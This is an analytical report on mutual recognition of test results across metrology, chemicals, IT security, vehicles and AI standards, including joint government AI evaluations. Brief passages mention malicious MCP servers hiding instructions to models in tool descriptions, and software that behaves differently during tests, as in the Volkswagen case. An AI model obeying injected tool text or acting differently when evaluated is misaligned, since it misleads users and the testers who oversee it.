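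Without a common standard, however, newcomers may do worse. Rosero Abad, Bekkers and Raiteri (2026) compared electric vehicles, game consoles, bank cards and home computers in *Open standards, closed standards or vertical integration?* Markets that began with open standards tended to have more competition. A firm that began by supplying the whole system was likely to stay ahead even after the market opened. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but Huawei's history fits the pattern. It entered the mobile business by making equipment for GSM, a standard that European firms had largely written, and within about twenty years it was selling more network equipment than any of them.

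## How countries come to accept each other's test results

Countries that use the same standard may still require their own tests, as China does for electronic products that already carry the European CE mark. Governments can remove the second test through mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts test results or certificates from another. They have done this for products as different as pesticides and headlamps, often without agreeing on how safe the products must be.

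### Three things to share

Countries can share a way of measuring, accept each other's results, and share a pass mark. Suppose a shipment of pork contains 8 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle. Two countries share a way of measuring if a laboratory in either would find about 8 micrograms. They accept each other's results if the importing country relies on the exporter's laboratory and does not test the meat again. They share a pass mark only if they agree on whether meat with 8 micrograms may be sold. A country that applies the Codex limit of 10 micrograms would admit the shipment, while China, which allows none, would reject it.

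The pass mark causes the most conflict because it determines which producers lose sales and how much risk consumers bear. Measurement is easier to share, since governments that disagree about the limit for a drug in meat still need to know how much of it the meat contains.

### Comparing national measurement institutes

Most industrial countries have a national institute that keeps references for mass, length, voltage and other quantities. Other laboratories calibrate their instruments against these references, so an error in one would spread to every factory and testing laboratory that depends on it. In October 1999, institutes from 38 member states of the Metre Convention and two international organisations signed an arrangement to recognise each other's references and certificates, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page by Japan's institute, AIST.

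BIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) relies mainly on "key comparisons", in which several institutes measure the same thing, such as a metal weight sent from one laboratory to the next. The organisers work out a reference value, and BIPM publishes how far each institute's result was from it, along with the uncertainty of that difference. The reference value gives everyone the same point of comparison. It need not be the best estimate of the true value, and one participant's result may be closer.

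Only the most experienced laboratories normally join the worldwide comparisons. Regional organisations run their own, and a few laboratories take part in both, which links the regional results to the worldwide reference value.

Each institute also needs a quality system, because a good result on one weight does not prove that it does careful work every day. The institute declares what it can measure and how accurately, and its regional organisation reviews these claims, sometimes with a visit from other institutes' experts. A joint committee of the regions then examines the claims before they go into a public database. By 2016 the database listed almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities, according to *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) by CIPM, the committee that supervises BIPM.

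The arrangement places few obligations on its members. An institute can recognise the others' references without recognising their certificates, and it can leave with six months' notice. The arrangement has no force in national or international law, and regulators can still reject a foreign certificate. These easy terms probably helped it grow. By January 2021 it covered institutes from 63 member states and 39 associates. The American, Chinese and Russian institutes all take part, and the American one, NIST, designed the database.

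### Do two laboratories agree?

Suppose laboratory A measures a quantity as 10.0 ± 0.2 and laboratory B measures it as 10.5 ± 0.3. The ± figures mean little until the laboratories state their coverage, which is how often such an interval should contain the true value. Assume both use 95%, as BIPM's comparisons do.

A's interval runs from 9.8 to 10.2 and B's from 10.2 to 10.8. They just touch, and a reader might conclude that the laboratories just about agree. But touching is too lenient a test, because it is unlikely that A erred downwards by its whole margin while B erred upwards by its whole margin. The better test compares the difference between the results with the uncertainty of that difference. If the two laboratories' errors are independent, the squares of the uncertainties add up:

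uncertainty of the difference = √(0.2² + 0.3²) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36

The results differ by 0.5, which is more than 0.36, so the laboratories disagree at the 95% level. If both had stated their uncertainties correctly and their errors followed a bell curve, a gap this large would occur about once in 150 comparisons. At least one laboratory has probably missed a source of error.

How serious the gap is depends on the coverage. If ± had meant one standard deviation, which covers about 68%, a gap of 0.5 would turn up about once in six comparisons and would not be a concern. It also depends on whether the two results are independent. If both laboratories had calibrated their instruments against the same reference, any error in it would shift both results equally and could not explain the gap, so the disagreement would be more serious than the formula suggests. For the same reason, two laboratories that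 share a reference can agree closely and both be wrong.

You cannot tell from two conflicting results which laboratory is at fault. Suppose a comparison among many other laboratories gives a reference value of 10.0 ± 0.1. A's result matches it, but B's is off by 0.5, which is more than the uncertainty of that difference, about 0.32 (√(0.3² + 0.1²), where 0.3 is B's stated uncertainty). If B cannot find the cause, BIPM's rules let it either withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty, here about ± 0.5. With the larger uncertainty, B can still calibrate instruments for customers who do not need greater precision.

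The institutes can do all this without a pass mark. But if a law allowed at most 10.3, the same object would pass at A and fail at B, and the exporter would have a reason to prefer A.

### Chemical safety data

Before a company can sell a new pesticide, governments want to know whether it causes cancer, kills fish or builds up in soil. The tests for one pesticide cost about €21.5 million. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data*. It legally binds members to accept each other's test data for their own assessments if the laboratory followed common test methods and common rules for running a study.

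The words "for assessment" limit the duty to accepting a study. A government can still interpret the results for itself and decide which studies it requires. Decisions can therefore differ widely, as they have for the weedkiller atrazine. The EU withdrew its approval in 2004 because atrazine was getting into groundwater at levels above the European limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre. The United States allows 3 micrograms per litre in drinking water, thirty times as much, and its farmers still use atrazine.

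The rules for running a study, called Good Laboratory Practice, are more about honesty and record-keeping than toxicology. Regulators began to worry about dishonest laboratories in the 1970s, when American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories, had made up results. Under the OECD's rules, a laboratory must write a study plan in advance, make one person responsible for the study, have independent staff check the work and keep the raw data. Inspectors can therefore audit a study long after it has ended, as the OECD points out in its answers to common questions. An audit can show whether the laboratory did what it reported, but not whether a result in rats applies to people.

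Each country runs a programme to inspect its own laboratories, and experts from other countries evaluate the programme. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists seven member countries that have not passed this evaluation, including Chile, Iceland and Latvia. They must accept data from the rest, with no guarantee that their own will be accepted. Seven countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have passed and take part fully.

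The OECD puts the net savings at about €309 million a year, a figure that depends on a guess about what would happen without the system. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gives the arithmetic. For pesticides, which account for most of the savings, companies launched 11 new products a year and sold each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Testing each product once cost 11 × €21.5 million, or €236.5 million. Based on a survey of the industry, the OECD assumed that each further region would otherwise have refused 35% of the data:

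2.5 further regions × 35% × €236.5 million ≈ €207 million a year

The saving would fall to €59 million if regulators would have refused only 10%, and rise to €591 million if they would have refused everything. The OECD considers 35% cautious, since governments would be unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. The companies surveyed benefit from the system and had little reason to understate its value. Still, the OECD's whole chemical safety programme costs about €8 million a year, so it almost certainly pays for itself. The OECD also estimates that sharing data on new industrial chemicals alone spares about 22,800 test animals a year.

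China is missing from the list. It has sent observers to the OECD's meetings on laboratory practice since 2005, and in 2013 it published a Chinese translation of the test guidelines. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *China in Talks to Join the OECD System* reported in the mid-2010s that China was discussing provisional membership. Provisional membership would have obliged China to accept foreign data at once, while other countries could keep refusing Chinese data until China's inspection programme passed its evaluation. It could also have conflicted with a Chinese rule that certain environmental tests must be done by laboratories in China. China may have judged that it would lose more than it gained by joining, at least at first.

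Some Chinese laboratories partly got around this by inviting foreign inspectors. Belgium's programme certified five of them in 2011 alone. But such a certificate does not oblige any other government to accept the laboratory's data.

### IT security certificates

The Common Criteria are a method for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The developer usually pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Experts from other member countries periodically check that body. The seven evaluation levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly evaluators examine the product, not how secure it is. At EAL2 they mostly test the product against an outline of its design. At EAL4 they also study the detailed design and some of the source code.

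Under an arrangement dating from 2000, members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, a conference report by the consultancy Corsec. In September 2014 a new arrangement lowered the limit to EAL2 for most products. The main exception, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, is for certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile". This is a document in which governments, vendors and laboratories jointly set out the security requirements for one type of product. Supporting documents describe how laboratories should test products against those requirements.

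The members' management committee had agreed on this direction in Paris two years earlier. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) gives the aim as "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results" and records that two countries objected to the EAL2 limit. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post from an evaluation laboratory, interprets the aim as an admission that the committee had failed to make evaluations equally strict everywhere and that some countries no longer trusted the others' certificates at the old levels.

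atsec earns its living from evaluations, but its explanation is plausible. At higher levels more depends on the evaluator's skill and curiosity, and two good evaluators may find different flaws in the same design. A fixed set of tests makes results easier to compare, but an evaluator who only follows the list may miss a flaw that nobody thought to put on it. The limit also reflected how far the governments trusted each other. A smaller group of European countries kept recognising EAL4 among themselves, and still higher levels for smart cards, under a separate agreement.

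The arrangement has grown from 26 members at the time of the change to 36 in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Most of the newcomers accept certificates but do not issue any. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019, saying that evaluations of single products were becoming less relevant to security and that few developers wanted them. Since then, certificates have also moved to an archive after five years, because an old evaluation is weak evidence of how well a product would resist new attacks.

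Members of the Common Criteria recognition arrangement include rivals such as India and Pakistan, but the membership list from NIAP, the American certification scheme, has neither China nor Russia on it. Both have still adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard. They share the method with the members but have no agreement with them to accept each other's certificates.

### Two agreements for cars

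In Europe a public authority must approve each new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. An independent organisation tests the design and writes a report, and the authority then grants "type approval". Under a UN agreement of 1958, each country chooses which of the UN's vehicle regulations to apply, and countries that apply the same regulation must accept each other's approvals under it (United Nations, 1959). The small circled E on many headlamps marks such an approval, and the number beside it identifies the country that granted it.

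These regulations set the pass mark as well as the test, so members of the 1958 agreement share all three. The members include the EU countries, Japan, Russia and Australia, but not the United States or China.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting national safety standards. The safety regulator does not approve designs in advance, but it buys some cars from dealers, tests them and can order a recall. Exhaust emissions are different, because a new model needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can go on sale. *The 58 Agreement* (2015), from the carmakers' international federation OICA, notes that the 1958 agreement recognises self-certification as an alternative. *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, from the German industry association VDA, therefore overstates the obstacle when it concludes that self-certification bars the United States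 from the agreement altogether. The practical difficulty is that the United States would have to admit cars on the basis of foreign safety approvals, and has none of its own to offer in return.

Governments wrote a second treaty to get around the problem, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the establishing of global technical regulations for wheeled vehicles* (1998). Under its terms, it could not take effect until the European Community, Japan and the United States had all joined. The United States signed first, on the day the treaty opened for signature, according to the US government's Trade Compliance Center. The treaty took effect in August 2000, and China became a member that December, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

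Members of the 1998 agreement write common technical regulations by consensus. A country that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it, and no member has to accept another's tests or approvals. Members can also agree on a test without setting a pass mark, as they did in 2014 with a laboratory driving cycle for measuring exhaust emissions. Europe and China both use the cycle, but Europe allows a petrol car 60 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and China allows 35, so a car that emits 45 can be sold in Europe but not in China.

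The two systems remain separate. In February 2026, *Worldwide level*, a page from the European research network Connected Automated Driving, still found no single worldwide framework for certifying vehicles. Rival countries do still take part in the 1998 agreement. The document list on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, shows that the United States and China both reported on their progress in November 2024.

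### Where rivals take part

| Arrangement | Must members accept foreign results? | Common pass mark? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement institutes (1999) | Yes, but regulators are not bound | No | Member | Member |
| Chemical safety data (1981) | Yes, for assessment | No | Member | Outside, but has translated the test methods |
| Common Criteria (2014) | Yes, up to EAL2 or under a joint profile | Only in joint profiles | Member | Outside, but uses the text |
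| UN vehicle agreement (1958) | Yes | Yes | Outside | Outside |
| UN vehicle agreement (1998) | No | Sometimes | Member | Member |

Only two of these arrangements include both the United States and China, and neither requires their regulators to admit a product because the other country tested it. China has almost always adopted the measurement methods but has been much slower to accept foreign results. The United States accepts foreign results more readily, but mostly from allies and from countries whose inspectors it has helped to evaluate.

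### What trust depends on

All these arrangements survived, so finding out what made them work requires comparing them with one that partly failed. In 1998, the United States and the EU signed an agreement to recognise each other's tests in six sectors. It worked for telecommunications equipment but failed for electrical safety, because the American workplace safety agency insisted on approving the laboratories itself. For inspections of medicine factories, it began to work only in 2017, after officials had spent three years observing each other's inspections. Although the two sides were close allies with good laboratories, they still needed to see how each other's inspectors worked.

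The object being tested also has to stay the same. The metal kilograms that countries once used as references drifted by only about 50 micrograms in a century, and institutes could compare them again at any time. Software can change with every update, which also complicates joint tests of AI models. It can even make a product behave differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. European authorities had approved such cars, and countries that relied on those approvals were deceived too. Repeating the laboratory test elsewhere would have given the same false result. Researchers in West Virginia found the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

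Without repeatable methods, a country cannot tell whether a foreign laboratory was careless or unlucky. The measurement institutes can quantify how much their results differ, as in the example above. The Common Criteria members had no such measure for deep evaluations, and they reduced the range of evaluations they would recognise.

Countries find it harder to trust each other's security evaluations, even when the methods are good. An evaluator who examines a firewall's source code may find a weakness that an intelligence service would like to use, and the National Security Agency, which runs the American certification scheme, also spies on foreign networks. A Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder whether the agency would report everything it found, and an American buyer could wonder the same about a Chinese evaluator. Neither side has much reason to hide the results of a voltage measurement.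 This difference probably explains why China belongs to the measurement arrangement and not to the Common Criteria one, although neither government has published its reasons.

Members also keep some right to refuse. A regulator can reject a calibration certificate, a government can ban a chemical after accepting the data, and a Common Criteria member can turn down a certificate for a product meant to protect classified information. Even under the 1958 agreement, a country can decline to apply a regulation. These rights weaken each agreement, but they also make joining less risky, and a government that joins can inspect other members' work before it has to rely on that work for anything important.

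## AI standards now in force and why firms adopt them

AI companies took months to adopt the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data. They waited more than three years for EN 18286, a European management standard for companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. The European Commission requested EN 18286 in May 2023, and it gained legal effect in October 2026.

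### A protocol that rivals took up

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. A model has to read a calendar to book meetings, or query a database to answer questions about sales. Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connector for each pair of AI product and tool, so connecting five products to 1,000 tools could take 5,000 connectors. If they all support one protocol, each product and tool needs only one piece of software, for a total of 1,005.

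Microsoft added MCP to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants, in March 2025. OpenAI announced support on 26 March, and the head of Google DeepMind promised it for the Gemini models on 9 April. The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, reported that developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers by December. These are programs that make a tool available to a model. The foundation was promoting the protocol, and it counted published servers rather than servers in use, but Anthropic's main rivals had clearly adopted MCP.

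No firm had to wait for the others to adopt MCP. When OpenAI adopted it, its products could use connectors that developers had already written for Claude. Adoption took modest work, and OpenAI could keep its earlier ways of connecting tools. In the formula with converters, k was close to 1, so each firm only had to compare q with c. Few customers had old equipment to replace, because AI products that act through tools were new.

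OpenAI's AGENTS.md, released in August 2025, was even easier to adopt. It is a text file of instructions for AI coding tools working on a software project, and more than 60,000 open-source projects had one by December.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to a new foundation run by the Linux Foundation. Firms that rely on a rival's protocol risk that the rival will later change it to suit its own products, and shared control reduces that risk. Control is still unequal, since The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's direction and budget. Rivals had adopted MCP months before the donation, so neutral ownership cannot explain its early spread, though it may help keep the protocol from splitting into separate versions.

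The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how a model connects to a tool, but not whether the tool is trustworthy. A malicious server can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. Guarding against this protects a firm's customers but doesn't give the firm any new connectors, so it needs another reason to pay for the protection.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that provide or use AI, in December 2023. The text, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), requires an organisation to:

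- decide which of its activities the management system covers;
- adopt an AI policy and make people responsible for it;
- assess AI risks and choose how to treat them;
- assess how its AI systems could affect people and society;
- train staff and keep records;
- audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct faults.

An annex lists controls for the organisation to consider. The organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept.

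An outside auditor first spends a day or two reviewing the policies and documents. In the second stage, auditors interview staff and watch how the processes work, which usually takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. Neither stage requires the auditor to test a model.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certification in January 2025 and said it was one of the first developers of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability at the time) to be certified. ISO did not publish specific rules for bodies that certify to the standard until July 2025, so the earliest certifiers relied mainly on general rules for auditing management systems.

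Anthropic said it hoped to reassure partners and the public. Salesforce, a business software company, presents its own certificate to customers as a "trust check". Some buyers make such checks a condition of doing business. Under Microsoft's Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program, new suppliers must meet the company's requirements, which cover AI systems, before they can start work.

Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's suppliers need ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Lippert, in *Microsoft SSPA v10 Updates*, wrote that suppliers with sensitive AI uses, such as those with legal or psychological effects on people, would have to obtain it. Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program v11 Overview*, on the next version, lists the certificate as an alternative to an independent assessment. Microsoft may have relaxed the rule, or Lippert may have overstated it. He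 works for Schellman, which certified Anthropic and sells such audits. Either way, suppliers face much the same choice as Walmart's food suppliers did.

A buyer cannot tell from the certificate how a model behaves. Suppose one company tolerates dangerous medical advice in 1 in 100 of its chatbot's answers, and another in 1 in 10,000. Both can obtain the certificate if they set a limit, test against it regularly and act when the chatbot exceeds it. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, made a similar complaint about AI standards in general, telling a conference that they "don't tell you how to measure good" (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*).

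A company that keeps records and assigns responsibility will probably notice problems sooner than one that does neither. But paperwork does not guarantee safety, since the peanut plant that an auditor rated "superior" had it too. A certificate is even weaker evidence about an AI model released months after the certificate was issued.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The requirements are broad. A system must, for example, be accurate enough for its purpose and allow effective human oversight. Harmonised standards supply the detail, through five steps:

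1. The Commission requests the standards. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. A committee drafts them. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text.
3. National standards bodies collect public comments and vote on the draft, usually with a second, formal vote at the end.
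4. The Commission checks the approved standard against the Act.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of compliance.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an authority that doubts a system has to show that the system breaks the law. If a company chose its own method, however, the company has to show that the method is good enough.

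JTC 21 missed its first deadline, April 2025, and the Commission moved it to August 2026, the month most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many participants who had never drafted a standard. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, members had struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover.

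In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took the exceptional measures of asking JTC 21 to let a small group of its experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and of skipping the formal vote on any standard whose first vote was positive. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that comments would then have to wait for the next version. This saved time but sacrificed some of the consensus that gives the standards their authority. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the process is.

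EN 18286, the quality management standard, was ahead of the others. Its public comment period ran from October 2025 to January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates its approval to June, and a standards catalogue shows the formal vote closing on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July, probably because it is describing a different formal step. The step that matters most in law, citation in the Official Journal, came on 14 October 2026, and the sources do not conflict on that date.

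The citation covers less than the publicity suggests, because EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, on how a provider organises its work. The requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and the European Commission's *Standardisation Request AI Act* mentions only those articles when it describes the presumption of conformity. Most of the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are unfinished. The cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027.

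The unfinished standards may also be a poor fit for some newer products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which studied the standards programme as it stood early that year, concludes that a high-risk AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. Finishing the standards would not solve this, because the problem lies in the Act itself.

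### Whose risks count

The EU could have saved time by using ISO/IEC 42001, which was ready in 2023. Trade law also favours international standards where they are appropriate. The Commission argues in effect that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate, because its goals and definitions do not match those of the EU AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ first in how they define "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and an organisation judges that effect against its own objectives. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm includes injury and interference with a person's fundamental rights.

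A hiring tool might wrongly reject one qualified applicant in 20 because of age. A company that looks only at its own objectives would count the lost talent and the chance of a lawsuit. If other good applicants are plentiful and rejected ones seldom sue, it might accept the error. Under the European definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company never pays for it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on people, but it lets the organisation decide how much weight to give them. The European draft defines quality as compliance with the law and drops the customer expectations that ISO 9001 includes. It also requires providers to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents.

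Companies can reuse much of their work on ISO/IEC 42001, because an annex to the draft matches the draft's clauses to that standard's. Europe also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, but this alone creates no presumption of compliance.

### A law that waited for its standards

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties when the standards were late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amended the Act, says the late standards had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

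The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission first proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, with the later dates as a limit. Some companies that disliked the duties sit on the drafting committees, and this plan would have given them a reason to draft slowly. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, but not all of it, because legislators have now moved the date once and companies may expect them to do so again. ARPA, by contrast, kept to its 1983 date for the switch to TCP/IP and granted exemptions one at a time.

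### The code for general-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties that the high-risk standards do not cover. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Instead of a standard, the companies have a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a process with nearly 1,000 participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, whose developers have to assess and reduce severe risks.

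OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, so they know what it will check, although signing does not create a presumption of compliance. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them. The code is therefore voluntary but backed by law, roughly as EN 18286 is.

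### The American route

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role.

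Testing happens under separate agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. It is unclear whether these agreements will be linked to the order's early-access system.

No law requires a company to sign an agreement, but refusing may have consequences. Developers sell to the federal government and depend on its decisions about exports. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the resulting system de facto licensing. Companies also benefit from the agreements because government testers know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a private laboratory may not. Nobody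 outside the companies can tell how much each motive matters.

NIST also writes voluntary guidance, including its AI Risk Management Framework and AI 800-2, which covers how to run evaluations. State law can give such guidance some force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company that substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI can cite this in its defence.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how it takes account of national and international standards, and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer with a lax framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework. However, outsiders can compare the frameworks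 because they are public.

It is unclear how long state AI laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

### The Chinese route

China makes market entry depend on a review. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Local regulators have acted against services that skipped it.

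The technical details come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its requirements of February 2024 list 31 risks, which range from threats to state power and "socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. They also contain something that the European and American texts above lack, a numerical pass mark for a model's answers:

- at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more answers must be acceptable;
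- the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse;
- it must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer.

The third test stops a company from passing the second with a model that refuses almost everything. The second test is somewhat imprecise because its sample can be as small as 300 questions, of which the model must refuse 285, or 95%. With that sample, a model that would refuse 94% of all such questions would still pass more than a quarter of the time, and a company that runs its own test can repeat it after failing.

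In April 2025 China turned these requirements into a national standard. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it risks failing the review. A separate standard on labelling AI-generated content has been compulsory since September 2025. China had written more than 50 AI standards by early 2026. Rules issued in April 2026 link ethics reviews to the filing system.

The Chinese system deals mainly with the output of AI services offered to the public. A model that a company uses only internally does not need to go through it, however capable the model is.

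| Standard or arrangement | What makes a firm comply | Pass mark for a model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Private gain | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Buyers and reputation | No |
| EN 18286 | Law, from December 2027 | No |
| EU code of practice | Law, and simpler dealings with the regulator | No; developers set their own risk limits |
| CAISI agreements | Informal pressure and useful test results | No |
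| SB 53 | State law | No; developers write their own framework |
| TC260 requirements | Access to the Chinese market | Yes, mainly for content |

### Do EU rules spread through market size?

The iPhone's worldwide switch to USB-C is a fair example of what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad because the European market is so large. Whether EU rules for AI spread this way depends largely on which part of a product they cover.

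Companies can easily offer different software in different places. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of publicly downloadable models, but did not license the versions that process images to companies and individuals based in the EU. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 and brought them to European iPhones about five months later. Both companies blamed European data or competition rules rather than the AI Act. Even so, if a company can switch off a feature in one region, it does not have to follow that region's rules for the feature elsewhere.

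Training a second model is much more expensive than changing a setting, so rules that affect training should have more effect abroad. Some evidence for this comes from China. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, avoids some questions about Chinese politics even when it runs on a computer outside China.

By the same reasoning, the EU's code of practice should have more influence abroad than its high-risk rules. When a developer evaluates a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the code, the evaluation also covers what it sells in Brazil, because the model is the same. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the code was finished. The code partly wrote down what they already did, and the size of the European market cannot explain practices that predate the code. California's law does not depend on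 market size in the same way, because most of the companies it targets have their headquarters in the state.

Other governments may copy the AI Act even if companies do not apply its rules outside the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk one. But Korea delayed fines for at least a year, and the United States has moved away from the European approach.

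The evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is weak so far, but the AI Act has not yet been properly tested. Its high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, and few companies have so far had to choose between selling one version of a product everywhere and making a separate version for the EU. If the effect appears, it will probably be in documentation and model testing, which a company can do once and reuse everywhere.

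## What governments learned from testing AI models together

A company can reuse one model evaluation in several countries only if the governments there trust the result. In November 2024, government AI institutes formed an international network to develop shared ways of testing. The network does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

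In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network in 2026, presents the new name as a return to the science of evaluation. The American government's institute takes part partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

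Members have published three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages, plus a cybersecurity part | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| Third, July 2025 | Unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking puzzles | Singapore, UK |

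### One model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same maths test, a set of school word problems called GSM8K. Singapore first got a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so its first settings had made the model's error rate look more than two and a half times as high.

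The British institute measured a score of 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American institute 96.4 ± 0.5. They did not state what confidence level these margins represent, but the margins match one standard deviation for a test with GSM8K's 1,319 questions. By the earlier rule for comparing two laboratories, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8, half the gap of 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 25 comparisons. Chance is even less likely to explain the gap because both institutes used the same questions, so their methods probably still differed in some way.

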